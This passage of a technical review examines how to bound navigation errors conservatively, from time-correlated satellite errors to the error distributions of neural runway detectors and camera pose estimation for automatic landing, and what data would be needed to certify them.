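Correlation also undermines the theorems, which require errors to be independent. Errors at neighbouring satellites are correlated, but the problem is much worse when a navigation system combines measurements over time, as most modern ones do. A *Kalman filter*, for example, blends each new measurement with a prediction from its previous estimate. Its current error is therefore a weighted sum of past measurement errors, many of which are nearly the same.

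Suppose a system averages 100 measurements taken one second apart. If their errors were independent, the average would have a tenth of the standard deviation of a single measurement. But if the errors have a correlation time of 100 seconds, the average's standard deviation is 86% as large as a single measurement's. A protection level set at 5.33 standard deviations, computed as if the errors were independent, would then be smaller than the actual error more than half the time.

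Assuming the longest plausible correlation time isn't safe either. For two measurements with errors of variance σ², weights a and b, and correlation r, the variance of the weighted sum is

σ² × (a² + b² + 2abr).

A higher correlation increases the variance if both weights are positive, but reduces it if the filter subtracts one measurement from the other, because a persistent error then cancels. A filter both adds and subtracts measurements, in proportions that change during the flight.

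*Frequency-domain overbounding* avoids the need to know the weights. Any error whose statistics stay constant over time is a combination of slow and fast fluctuations, and its *power spectrum* s(ω) gives the variance at each frequency ω. A steady linear filter multiplies each frequency by its own factor H(ω), so the variance of its output is

∫ |H(ω)|² s(ω) dω.

The factor |H(ω)|² is never negative, so if the filter's designer assumes a spectrum at least as high as the true one at every frequency, the predicted variance is at least as large as the true variance for any H(ω). Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger (2020), in *Overbounding Sequential Estimation Errors Due to Non-Gaussian Correlated Noise*, report that the result also holds for Kalman filters that change over time.

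The designer still needs a spectrum that is simple enough to use. The usual choice is a *Gauss-Markov process*, in which the error keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value at each step and adds fresh Gaussian noise. With variance σ² and correlation time τ, its spectrum is

s(ω) = (2σ²/τ) / (ω² + 1/τ²).

García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, find the best such bound when τ lies somewhere between τ_min and τ_max. Let the bounding model have variance kσ² and correlation time T. At slow frequencies, the spectrum is 2σ²τ, which is highest for τ_max, so the bound needs kT ≥ τ_max. At fast frequencies, it is 2σ²/(τω²), which is highest for τ_min, so the bound needs k/T ≥ 1/τ_min. Multiplying the two conditions gives k² ≥ τ_max/τ_min. The smallest possible values are therefore

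k = √(τ_max/τ_min) and T = √(τ_min × τ_max),

and García Crespillo and colleagues prove that this model also stays above the true spectrum at every frequency in between.

If the correlation time is between 10 and 100 seconds, the model uses a correlation time of 32 seconds and 3.2 times the variance. The earlier method multiplied the variance by the full ratio τ_max/τ_min, which is 10 in this case. For reflections, whose correlation time ranges from 10 to 900 seconds, the variance increases 9.5 times instead of 90. Even with the best model, not knowing the correlation time of reflections therefore triples the standard deviation.

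### Finding the spectrum in real data

Designers can narrow that range by estimating the spectrum from recordings, but estimates from short recordings are noisy. *Sequential ARAIM Evaluation Using Time-Domain Versus Frequency-Domain Error Correlation Bounding Methods* (2021) notes that models of the error at a single moment are based on many years of data, but researchers had only recently begun to evaluate changes in the error over time as thoroughly.

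The usual method bounds the worst spectrum among several estimates, so one unusual stretch of data can inflate the whole model. In 2025, *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* proposed bounding the distribution of the estimates instead. The method cuts the recording into segments, calculates the power of each segment at each frequency, and looks for a Gauss-Markov process that would produce higher powers than the recorded ones at every percentile. The process then also has a higher average power at each frequency. Because the average power across long segments is the spectrum, the model bounds the spectrum too.

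The test data came from a receiver on a car parked for 24 hours on the top floor of a garage in Tucson, Arizona. The reflection errors were divided by a standard deviation that depended on elevation. For these scaled errors, the new method produced a model with a correlation time of 180 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.35. The older method gave 270 seconds and 2.2, so the new model has less than 40% of the older model's variance. A second new method bounds the products of pairs of errors a fixed time apart. It succeeded on this data, whereas the older equivalent found no lower bound because some of the estimated correlations were negative.

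Both methods assume the recording is representative. The recording covers a single day at an open site with few reflections, and its ten-minute segments provide little information about errors that persist for hours.

### When persistent errors aren't Gaussian

A bound on the variance is enough if the errors are Gaussian, because the variance then determines the tail. Otherwise the tail needs a separate bound. Langel and colleagues combine the spectrum with a method called *symmetric overbounding*. They take a CDF overbound for a single measurement error and stretch it by the ratio

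(largest possible standard deviation of the filter's error) / (smallest possible standard deviation of the measurement error).

Langel and colleagues tested this on a simple simulated positioning problem with satellite distance errors that had a variance of 1 square metre. When the errors were Gaussian, the frequency-domain bound held by itself. When the errors had heavier tails, it failed in the tails of the position error. A Gaussian overbound for one heavy-tailed error needed a variance of 2.72 square metres, so the combined method increased that error's contribution to the standard deviation by a factor of 1.65. The combined bound held in all the results they show.

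The simulation had twenty million trials, so by the 3/n rule it could not support a claim that a probability is much below 1.5×10⁻⁷. The heavy-tailed errors followed a *t*-distribution, and no Gaussian can bound its power-law tail everywhere. Langel and colleagues found their bounding Gaussian by trial and error from forty million simulated values, so it is valid only out to roughly the most extreme of those values.

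The method also makes strong assumptions about the errors. Each error source must still meet DeCleene's conditions, and its statistics must not change over time. The sequence of errors from each source must also have an *elliptical* distribution, which is roughly a Gaussian sequence multiplied by a single random scale. This describes a flight on which all the errors are unusually large, but not a flight with small errors and one sudden outlier. Langel and colleagues say that designers must validate these assumptions, or show how to relax them, before relying on the bound.

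### What a learned sensor would have to replace

A camera with a neural network starts without most of this support. To make the same argument, its designer would need:

- a model of what causes the errors, good enough to predict their size and to sort images into groups with similar errors;
- enough independent samples in each group, collected with the same version of the network that will fly;
- a reason to believe in the assumed tail beyond the largest recorded error, and an inflation factor to match;
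- limits on how strongly errors depend on each other, both within an image and from one image to the next;
- a list of faults with defensible probabilities, and a monitor that can detect them without knowing the aircraft's true position.

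## What do the errors of runway detectors and pose estimators look like?

The keypoint network and the pose calculation are usually the last two of three stages in a camera-based landing system. In the first stage, another neural network, the detector, finds the runway in the full image and draws a box around it. The keypoint network then processes only the part of the image inside the box.

Each stage produces a different kind of error. The detector can miss the runway or draw a box around something else. The keypoint network can place a corner a fraction of a pixel off, or on the wrong edge. The pose calculation can turn a two-pixel error into a position error of 25 metres or 250 metres, depending on the distance to the runway.

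### Scatter of about a pixel

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built and tested the second stage at Stanford University and Airbus. They added a layer to standard image-recognition networks, which reduce a crop of 224 by 224 pixels to a coarse grid. The layer computes a heat map over this grid for each of the four runway corners. The values in each heat map become probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted corner is the average of the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities, so it can fall between grid cells and be accurate to less than a pixel.

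A separate output predicts two standard deviations for each corner, one horizontal and one vertical, so the prediction for each coordinate is a Gaussian. Training maximizes the probability density of the true corner positions under these Gaussians. A small standard deviation raises the density when the predicted position is nearly right and lowers it sharply when the position is far off. The network therefore learns to predict larger standard deviations for harder images.

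The images came from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. Most of its images are renderings from Google Earth. Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image so that it contained the whole runway, so their results apply only when a detector has already located the runway correctly.

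The three networks Valentin and colleagues tried had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. With a conventional output layer in place of the heat maps, the same networks had mean errors of 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels. These errors are measured in pixels of the crop. When a runway was too large to fit in the crop, they halved the resolution until it did, so one crop pixel can cover several pixels of the original image.

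The remaining tests used the network with a mean error of 0.80 pixels. Its predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel, which is consistent with that mean error, because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel has a mean absolute error of 0.80 pixels. But if one coordinate in a thousand were 20 pixels off, the mean would rise only to 0.82.

Predictions are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. To check this, Valentin and colleagues took each predicted Gaussian, found the value that the true coordinate should stay below with a given probability, and counted how often it did. For probabilities from 0 to 1, the observed frequencies were close to the predicted ones, but the network was slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20%.

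A correction of 20% matters much more in the tail of the distribution than in the middle. If the errors are exactly Gaussian but 20% larger than predicted, an interval that should contain the true position 95% of the time contains it 90% of the time. Errors should exceed a limit of 5.33 predicted standard deviations once in ten million times, but they exceed it about 90 times as often.

The training objective may explain part of the overconfidence. In the paper's formula for it, the logarithm of the predicted variance has twice its proper weight, so a network that minimised the formula exactly would predict standard deviations about 30% too small. The doubled weight may only be a misprint.

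### The case for a Gaussian

Valentin and colleagues give two reasons for using a Gaussian. The first is the *central limit theorem*, by which the sum of many independent errors tends towards a Gaussian. Errors in locating a corner have several independent sources, including camera noise, the pixel grid, changes in lighting and network imperfections. The second is that a Gaussian is easy to carry through the pose calculation.

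Besides the calibration curve, they measured how badly the four predicted corners in each validation image fit the best camera pose. The distribution of this misfit closely matched the one that Gaussian errors would produce.

The central limit theorem gives good reason to expect a bell shape near the middle of the error distribution, but it guarantees little about the tail when the error has few sources. Suppose an error is the sum of ten independent parts of equal size, each with exponential tails. The sum exceeds two standard deviations 4.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian, a difference too small to detect with a thousand images. But it exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about fifty times as often as a Gaussian does.

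The theorem also requires that no single source of error dominates. When a network mistakes one edge for another, that mistake accounts for nearly all of the error. Lighting causes a separate problem because it affects all four runway corners in an image at once. Each corner's error could still be Gaussian, but the four errors would not be independent, and the position calculation requires them to be.

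### What a thousand images can show

The 1,261 validation images have eight coordinates each, which gives 10,088 errors. If these were all independent and none exceeded some limit, the 3/n rule would show only that the probability of exceeding it is below 3×10⁻⁴. This bound is 3,000 times the 10⁻⁷ used for satellite approaches. Errors in the same image are probably related, and counting each image only once raises the bound to 2.4×10⁻³.

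A calibration curve is less sensitive than a count of large errors. A failure that affects one coordinate in a thousand moves the curve by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas with 1,261 independent images, chance alone typically moves the middle of the curve by 1.4 points. The curve also averages over all images, so a network that is overconfident about distant runways and underconfident about near ones can still look well calibrated.

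The curve does show that the predicted standard deviations are about the right size for typical images from this dataset, which is enough to decide how to weight each corner in the pose calculation. It doesn't show whether this holds for unfamiliar runways, because Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so many runways probably appear in both the training and validation sets. They warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, and they call for more studies with real photographs.

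### Offsets on unfamiliar runways

Some evidence about unfamiliar runways comes from a joint project on a neural landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean completed with the FAA in 2021. The company's report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), plots the distributions of the network's errors as well as their averages.

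Daedalean's network predicts six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its two sides and the *vanishing point* where the sides would meet if they continued to the horizon. It doesn't predict the runway's corners because trees can hide them and small errors in their positions cause large errors in height. Four copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, each predict the six numbers and a Gaussian uncertainty, and the system combines the four results.

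On the training images, the errors were centred on zero. On a runway the network had never seen, they spread more widely and their medians moved away from zero. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of its training runways. They also found smaller offsets with simpler causes. For example, the training images were tilted at random, but the aircraft's wings were usually level in the validation images, and this mismatch left a slight vertical offset.

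They then divided each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the predicted standard deviations were right, the results would have a standard deviation of 1. On the validation images, the six standard deviations were between 0.51 and 0.73, so this system was underconfident, unlike the later Stanford network. The horizontal position of the vanishing point had a mean error of 0.28 predicted standard deviations, which is half the actual standard deviation of its errors. These figures exclude one runway whose errors were too far off centre for the rest of the analysis.

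A *quantile plot* compares sorted errors with the values expected from a Gaussian, so Gaussian errors fall on a straight line. Daedalean's errors followed the line in the middle and deviated from it mostly at the extremes. An overbound has to hold at the extremes, but Balduzzi and colleagues treat the errors as Gaussian in the rest of their analysis.

They also attach a probability of 10⁻⁷ to their results. This is the chance that the test images are so unrepresentative that the estimated means and standard deviations are wrong, not the chance of a large error. The calculation assumes Gaussian errors and a test set of a million images, which Daedalean had not collected.

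More recently, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) tested runway detection at unseen airports. Its dataset contains about 110,000 images of runways at 260 busy airports, rendered with three satellite-map services and two flight simulators. The training set excludes about half of the airports. Detectors were scored by *mean average precision*, which falls with both missed runways and false alarms. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by a required amount. One detector scored 0.97 out of 1 when the required overlap was 50% and 0.81 when it was 75%, and its average over requirements up to 95% was 0.70. The detector therefore found nearly all the runways but often drew the box inexactly.

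Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, reported an average of 0.97 for a similar detector on images from the original LARD. Those images each have only one labelled runway, while many in LARD 2.0 show several, so the lower score is not due to new airports alone.

Detector performance also depended on the source of the images. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources. Since changing the rendering software had this effect, switching to a real camera could too, but LARD 2.0 contains no photographs to test this. The original LARD includes some photographs from real landings, but Zouzou and colleagues mix them with rendered images in their test set and don't report separate results.

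Zouzou and colleagues measured box errors in pixels. They used *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled images to find how far each edge of the box must move outwards to cover a chosen share of the errors. They allowed a 30% chance that the enlarged box would still cut off part of the runway, or 7.5% for each edge. Both detectors needed a larger margin on the left than on the right, with 10.4 and 7.8 pixels for one and 11.8 and 8.9 for the other. The margins would be equal if the errors were centred on zero and had the same shape at both edges. Because two different networks err in the same direction, the cause may be in the images or the labels.

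Without the margins, the detectors scored 97% and 98% when a box had to overlap the true one by half, but only about 1% when it also had to contain the whole runway. Even small errors can make the second score low. If each edge of the box is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true edge, all four fall outside only one time in sixteen. Daedalean's system makes the box three times larger before cropping, so small errors don't cut off the runway.

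The runway's stated position can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was usually off by a few metres, and they had to recalculate the corners for each source of images. In an image 3,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a sideways error of 3 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres is about 4 pixels, which is several times the mean error of the Stanford networks. On one of Daedalean's test approaches, the database had a slightly wrong runway width, and the system underestimated both distance and height. These errors are constant offsets that would remain even if the network were perfect.

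### Wrong edges and wrong runways

Valentin and colleagues show an image in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They call this a common failure mode but don't say how often it occurs.

They tested whether such errors are detectable by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's prediction for every validation image, then recalculating how badly the corners fit the best camera pose. The misfit was clearly larger than for the unshifted predictions, because no camera pose fits both correct near corners and misplaced far corners.

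This is encouraging, but the test covers only one size of error. An error of 184 metres on the ground can also be small in the image. If the same 3,000-pixel camera is on a standard approach, 2 kilometres from a 3-kilometre runway, moving the far end 184 metres closer shifts it by only 2.4 pixels. If the runway is 1,200 metres long and the aircraft is 500 metres away, the shift is about 8 pixels. A test that separates the two groups clearly at short range may therefore fail to separate them at long range.

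A misplaced far end also moves two corners at once. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner fails independently with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so a given pair would fail together only once in a hundred million images. If confusion about the far end causes many of the failures, double failures could be nearly as frequent as single ones. By the 3/n rule, supporting even the single-corner probability would take 30,000 independent corners without a failure, or at least 7,500 images. In August 2026, Bruvik and colleagues still listed tests on real runway images as future work.

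These errors may spread over a range of intermediate sizes instead of forming a second peak like the one in the earlier example, where a wrong edge was always about 20 pixels away. The Stanford network averages over its heat map, so if the heat map is split between the right edge and a wrong one, the predicted corner falls somewhere between the two. Errors spread out in this way would be harder to separate from ordinary scatter.

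The detector can make much larger mistakes. Daedalean flew eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021, with FAA staff on board. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway. The system worked well on two of four approaches to a runway it hadn't seen in training. On the other two, it detected several runways, including a parallel one, and couldn't establish a track on the right one. Its uncertainty was then very high, and it gave no guidance.

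That was the safe outcome. If the system had mistaken a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one, the corners would still have fitted a camera pose well, and the estimated position would have been wrong by the distance between the runways.

Missing a runway is less dangerous than finding a false one. Thys and colleagues treat weather that hides the runway as a loss of service, not of integrity, and assume it affects one approach in twenty. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that random false detections are unlikely to line up over several frames and form a track. The calculation doesn't apply to the false runways in their flight tests, which were real objects that stayed in view. Balduzzi and colleagues expect better training data to eliminate such errors.

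### Distance, light and weather

Daedalean's network made some of its largest errors when the runway was very far away. The runway was small and blurred, and its sides looked almost parallel, so a slight error in the angle between them moved the vanishing point a long way. Other large errors occurred just before the aircraft crossed the start of the runway, where the network had seen few examples. Some large errors turned out to be mistakes in the labels, and in the case that Balduzzi and colleagues show, the network was right. Measuring rare errors therefore requires labels that are wrong even less often than the network.

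The pose calculation makes distance matter even more. In the simplest case, the system estimates distance from the apparent width of the runway. With the 3,000-pixel camera, a runway 30 metres wide appears 26 pixels wide at 3 kilometres. If the network measures the runway 2 pixels too narrow, the estimated distance is 250 metres too long, and if it measures 2 pixels too wide, the estimate is 214 metres too short. At 1 kilometre, the same errors change the estimate by only about 25 metres. So even a symmetric pixel error gives a lopsided distance error, whose size grows roughly with the square of the distance.

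The flight tests roughly measure the error of the complete system. On the first approach, its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. One nautical mile from the runway, that is about 15 metres in height, while the vertical alert limit for a Category I approach is between 10 and 35 metres. The comparison can't be much more precise, because Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the GPS position is itself uncertain by 10 metres.

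Height is a weak point in other designs too. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, built in a flight simulator, that uses a network to find the runway and conventional image matching to locate its corners. The camera's height estimates were less reliable than its other estimates, so the system took height from a barometer.

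Their system also ignores a corner that jumps too far from its previous position and uses a predicted position instead. This removes sudden outliers, but if the runway really has moved in the image, the prediction is wrong and may stay wrong for several frames.

Shoouri and colleagues use *falsification*, in which software searches for conditions that make the landing violate a stated requirement. This search can find large errors that random testing would miss, but it can't show how likely those errors are, because it targets bad conditions.

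Light affected how early Daedalean's system could find the runway. As the sun set during the second flight, the distance at which the system first gave guidance fell from about 1.4 nautical miles to just over 1. On the final landing, in light well below its stated limits, the system didn't find the runway. FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it.

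Thys and colleagues expect poor light and reflections from the runway surface to increase the spread of the errors, and they leave large offsets and outliers to a separate monitor. These datasets don't establish how much the spread increases in bad weather. LARD 2.0 covers only good weather, partly because some of its image sources can't simulate other weather, and Balduzzi and colleagues say they needed more training images from bad weather.

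### Errors that last for seconds

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so their errors are related. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how many seconds of video provide as much information as one independent sample. The average over the training approaches was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the quantity, and one quantity reached 6 seconds on an approach from the validation set. At the system's six frames per second, about twenty frames provide as much information as one independent sample. Their simulations of the complete system still treat the errors in successive frames as independent.

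By one estimate, collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight, and labelling them would take 20 people six weeks. Those images would contain about 50,000 independent samples, enough to show that a probability is below 6×10⁻⁵. The thirty million independent samples needed to show that it is below 10⁻⁷ would take about three years of continuous approach video, still far less than the 340 years for one satellite monitoring station.

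But the estimate of three seconds is probably too favourable. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how the errors fluctuate around their average on each approach, which leaves out any offset that lasts for the whole approach. On unfamiliar runways, the errors have such offsets. An entire approach provides only one sample of such an offset, and repeated approaches to the same runway may add little. If each runway counts as one sample, even the roughly 980 runways on the list for LARD 2.0 could show only that fewer than 0.3% of runways cause a large offset.

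## Does a conservative bound on neural perception errors exist, and how large is it?

In one sense a bound always exists, because every distribution overbounds itself. Trilles and colleagues list this among the basic properties of overbounding. But a designer can't use an unknown distribution, and needs a known bound that certainly holds for the true errors. Such a bound exists for a camera, because the edges of the image limit how large the errors can be.

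### The edges of the image

If a runway corner lies inside the image and the network also places it inside the image, the error in its horizontal coordinate can't exceed the image width W in either direction. A left bound that always equals −W and a right bound that always equals +W therefore form a valid paired overbound for any network, runway or weather, and proving this requires no data.

This bound is far too wide to use. The camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated has images 4,000 pixels wide, a focal length of 25 millimetres and pixels 3.4 micrometres across, so its focal length is 25/0.0034, or about 7,353, pixels. An object at a distance of D metres shifts by 7,353/D pixels for each metre the camera moves sideways. At 2 kilometres, one pixel corresponds to 27 centimetres of sideways movement. If every corner were 4,000 pixels off, the sideways position would be wrong by more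 than a kilometre, far beyond the alert limit of 40 metres.

The network built by Valentin and colleagues has a tighter limit. It averages over positions in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, so its predicted corner can't lie outside the crop. If the crop also contains the true corner, the error is at most 224 crop pixels. But from 2 kilometres away on a 3-degree approach, a 3-kilometre runway is about 230 pixels tall in the simulated camera's image. It fits in the crop only at half resolution, so the limit becomes 448 original pixels, which is still well over 100 metres sideways. If the detector has put its box around the wrong object, the crop may not contain the true corner.

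### Distance has no edge

A limit on pixel errors doesn't always limit the position error. From a distance D, a runway 50 metres wide appears

w = 7,353 × 50 / D

pixels wide, which is 184 pixels at 2 kilometres. If the system estimates distance from this width and measures half the true value, it puts the aircraft 4 kilometres away. If it measures 1 pixel, it puts the aircraft 368 kilometres away, and as w approaches zero the estimate grows without bound. Yet the error in the width is never more than 184 pixels in these cases, less than 5% of the image.

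When distance is estimated from the runway's width in the image, no Gaussian can overbound the distance error everywhere, even if the pixel errors are exactly Gaussian. A Gaussian width has some probability density near zero, so the estimated distance exceeds a very large value x with a probability proportional to 1/x. But if each edge of the runway has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the width has to be off by 130 standard deviations before this matters, and the probability of that is below 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰. A designer can ignore such a tail, or have the system reject distances that are plainly impossible. Whether a bound is usable depends on its size at the probabilities in the risk budget.

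### From pixels to metres

To compare a pixel bound with an alert limit, we need the weights in the position calculation. Suppose the simulated camera is 2 kilometres from the start of the 3-kilometre runway, on a 3-degree approach. It points level along the centreline, and other instruments supply its orientation. A least-squares fit to the four corners then gives eight weights for each direction, one per pixel coordinate.

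The squares of the weights add if the eight errors are independent, and the absolute values of the weights add if every error takes the most harmful sign. The table gives both totals.

| Direction | Independent errors (metres per pixel of standard deviation) | Worst signs (metres per pixel of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Height | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| Along the track | 11.2 | 27.2 |

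With independent Gaussian errors of 1 pixel and a K-factor of 5.33, the protection levels are 1.0 metre sideways, 3.0 metres in height and 60 metres along the track. The first two are small, but the third exceeds 40 metres, so the camera would need a supplementary distance measurement even if its errors were Gaussian.

### One coordinate in ten thousand

Suppose that one coordinate in 10,000 is grossly wrong, the rate that Bruvik and colleagues assumed for corners. To keep the example favourable, suppose also that the gross errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −100 and 100 pixels. All other errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. This distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so every theorem discussed so far applies to it.

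Core-tail overbounding fails first. If the gross errors form the tail, each of the eight coordinates has a tail probability of 10⁻⁴, for a total of 8×10⁻⁴. That is 4,000 times the integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷, so the protection level is infinite. It is still infinite at the looser risk of 10⁻⁵ that Bruvik and colleagues used, because the total is 80 times that risk.

DeCleene's overbound is finite. Errors approach 100 pixels about one time in 10,000, so a single Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 21 pixels to cover them. A strict Gaussian pair keeps the standard deviation at 1 pixel but needs a shift of 100 pixels. That shift alone adds 125 metres to the vertical protection level, while the alert limit is between 10 and 35 metres.

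Because the example is invented, we can also calculate the exact level. The table uses a risk of 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a K-factor of 5.33.

| Bound | Sideways (metres) | Height (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 12 | 29 |
| DeCleene's Gaussian overbound | 20 | 63 |
| Strict Gaussian pair | 34 | 128 |
| Core-tail, with gross errors in the tail | Infinite | Infinite |

Even the strict pair stays under 40 metres sideways. Both finite bounds exceed the loosest vertical alert limit, but the exact level doesn't. A better bounding method could in principle close the gap between the bounds and the exact level.

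However, no method could meet the 10-metre limit, because a valid bound can't be smaller than the errors it covers. A single vertical error of 35 pixels at one of the far corners, or a horizontal error of about 36 pixels at one of the near corners, changes the computed height by 10 metres. In this example, the height is therefore wrong by more than 10 metres in about one image in 4,000, which is over a thousand times the allowed rate.

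### Corners in the same image

The example assumed that the eight errors are independent. According to *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk*, this assumption is justifiable for satellite distances measured at a single moment, though Inside GNSS is more sceptical. It is harder to justify for the four corners of a runway, because their estimated positions all depend on the same lens, exposure and neural network, while each satellite at least has its own clock and its own path through the sky.

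*Integrity of Visual Navigation* shows how a single cause can shift several image features together. When part of an image is overexposed, the edge of the bright area determines where the corners appear, so neighbouring corners shift in similar ways. Motion blur can create a second set of corners, each displaced from a real one by about the same amount.

Suppose *n* errors each have a standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation ρ. Their sum has a standard deviation of

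σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

The sum of n errors, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of √n × σ if the errors are independent and n × σ if they are fully correlated. With eight errors, the two values are 2.8σ and 8σ. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors gives 3.7σ, 30% more than for independent errors.

In a pose calculation the weights have different signs, so the effect of correlated errors depends on how the corners move together. If all four corners shift one pixel to the right, the sideways position changes by 0.33 metres, the most that one-pixel errors can change it. The estimated distance doesn't change, because the left and right corners have opposite weights. If glare makes the runway look one pixel wider on each side, the sideways position stays correct, but the distance changes by 13 metres and the height by 0.64 metres. A designer therefore has to know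 the pattern of the correlation as well as its strength.

Shared causes matter most for gross errors. In the invented example, the exact vertical level of 29 metres depended on the two far corners almost never failing together. If the network instead misplaces the whole far end, still once in 10,000 images, both corners have the same gross vertical error. The height error can then reach 57 metres, and it exceeds 35 metres about 200 times as often as the integrity risk allows.

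### A bound without independence

A designer who can't establish independence can assume that every error takes its most harmful sign. By the triangle inequality,

|e| ≤ |S₁||ε₁| + |S₂||ε₂| + … + |Sₙ||εₙ|.

*AMISS* (2026), a framework for navigation by magnetic maps, uses this inequality to bound the position error that nominal measurement errors can cause.

Suppose each error has a chosen limit bᵢ and exceeds it with probability pᵢ. If no error exceeds its limit, then by the inequality the position error is at most the sum of the terms |Sᵢ|bᵢ. The probability that at least one error exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the pᵢ. This holds whatever the dependence between the errors, and the errors don't need to be symmetric or have a single peak. Because the limits add directly, each error needs to be checked at only one point, unlike in the satellite formula.

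For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and a total risk of 10⁻⁷, each of the eight coordinates may exceed its limit with a probability of 1.25×10⁻⁸, so the limit is 5.69 standard deviations. The protection levels are then 1.9 metres sideways and 7.1 metres in height, about twice the levels for independent errors. This increase is modest, and it avoids assuming that the errors are independent, which they probably are not.

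With one gross error in 10,000, the same method gives 33 and 128 metres, nearly the same as the strict pair. Each limit must exceed 100 pixels because a probability of 10⁻⁴ is far more than a single coordinate is allowed.

Tighter bounds require knowing something about how the errors vary together. *Symmetric overbounding of correlated errors*, for example, extends overbounding to correlated time series whose joint distribution meets a certain condition. For runway images, the designer would first have to measure how the errors of the four corners are related, including in the rare images where the network fails.

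### The fit is only approximately a weighted sum

All of these methods bound a weighted sum of measurement errors, but a camera's position error is only approximately such a sum. Bruvik and colleagues use a linear approximation of the camera's projection around the estimated pose, and they say their protection levels are valid only to within that approximation.

The approximation is good for small errors. For example, if the distance is estimated from the width of the near end alone, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel at each edge, a width error of 5.33 standard deviations is 7.5 pixels. When the measured width is too small by that amount, the approximation predicts a distance error of 82 metres at 2 kilometres, and the actual error is 86 metres. At 5 kilometres, it predicts 513 metres, and the actual error is 571 metres. The approximation gets worse as the runway gets smaller in the image,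 and when the measured width is too small, it errs in the dangerous direction by underestimating the distance error.

Paired bounds can handle this case exactly. In their proof, the left bound, the true error and the right bound stay in order on every draw. A function that only rises, or only falls, as each error grows preserves or reverses that order. The estimated distance always falls as the measured width grows, so the designer can put the width bounds into the distance formula, as long as the width stays above zero.

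The full fit doesn't have this property, because its weights depend on the pose. In the four-corner fit, moving a near corner down in the image raises the computed height slightly at 2 kilometres and lowers it slightly at 5. A designer can't decide in advance which end of the pixel bound is harmful, and has to search for the worst combination.

The fit can also go wrong without any pixel errors. The computer starts from a guess at the pose and improves it step by step, so it may settle on a *local minimum*, a pose that fits better than its neighbours but isn't the best one. In a simulation in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, five features were in exactly the right places, but a poor starting guess led to a wrong position and orientation. The remaining misfit can be nearly as small as at the correct pose, so checking it won't reliably detect the error. A bound on pixel errors can't cover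 this failure, so the list of faults needs a separate entry for it.

A normal landing is a relatively easy case. According to Valentin and colleagues, standard algorithms can solve the fit when the aircraft is at least 1 degree above the ground as seen from the runway, and a usual approach is at 3 degrees. The estimate from the previous image is also a good starting guess, unless that estimate was wrong.

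### Rejecting outliers first

Designers can try to remove gross errors before bounding the rest. In 2022, navigation researchers tested this on *stereo visual odometry*, which estimates a vehicle's motion from how landmarks appear to move in the images from two side-by-side cameras. They compared each landmark's measured three-dimensional position in one frame with the position predicted from the previous frame and the vehicle's true motion. They then looked for a Gaussian overbound on the differences.

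Many gross errors passed the three standard checks for bad matches in their software. The overbound needed a much larger standard deviation in a residential scene full of similar roofs, roads and leaves than in a car factory with moving robot arms and flashes from welding. A bound fitted to one scene would therefore have been too small or too large for the other.

The researchers added two checks. One drops a feature if its best and second-best matches are too similar. The other drops any landmark that seems to move more than about 1.5 metres between frames, because a real vehicle can't move that far in that time. With both checks, the factory and the residential scene needed nearly the same standard deviation, and so did eight other scenes with different light, seasons and weather. The motion check accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers scaled up the values to be cautious,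 and two new scenes then stayed within them.

This is the best evidence so far that an overbound on camera errors can carry over from one setting to another. However, it comes from a conventional feature detector, and part of the improvement follows from how the motion check works. If the check accepts a landmark, and the camera's true motion would also have moved it by less than 1.5 metres, the remaining error can't exceed 3 metres. The check therefore limits the errors, as the edges of the image do, but far more tightly.

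### What a conditional bound guarantees

The resulting bound is conditional. It covers errors that pass the checks, in scenes like those in the dataset, and the researchers fitted it only down to a probability of 10⁻⁵. Even for eight errors, the uncovered parts could add up to 8×10⁻⁵, or 400 times an integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷. The system also has to account for gross errors that get through:

P(error exceeds protection level) ≤ P(a gross error passes the checks) + P(error exceeds protection level and no gross error passes).

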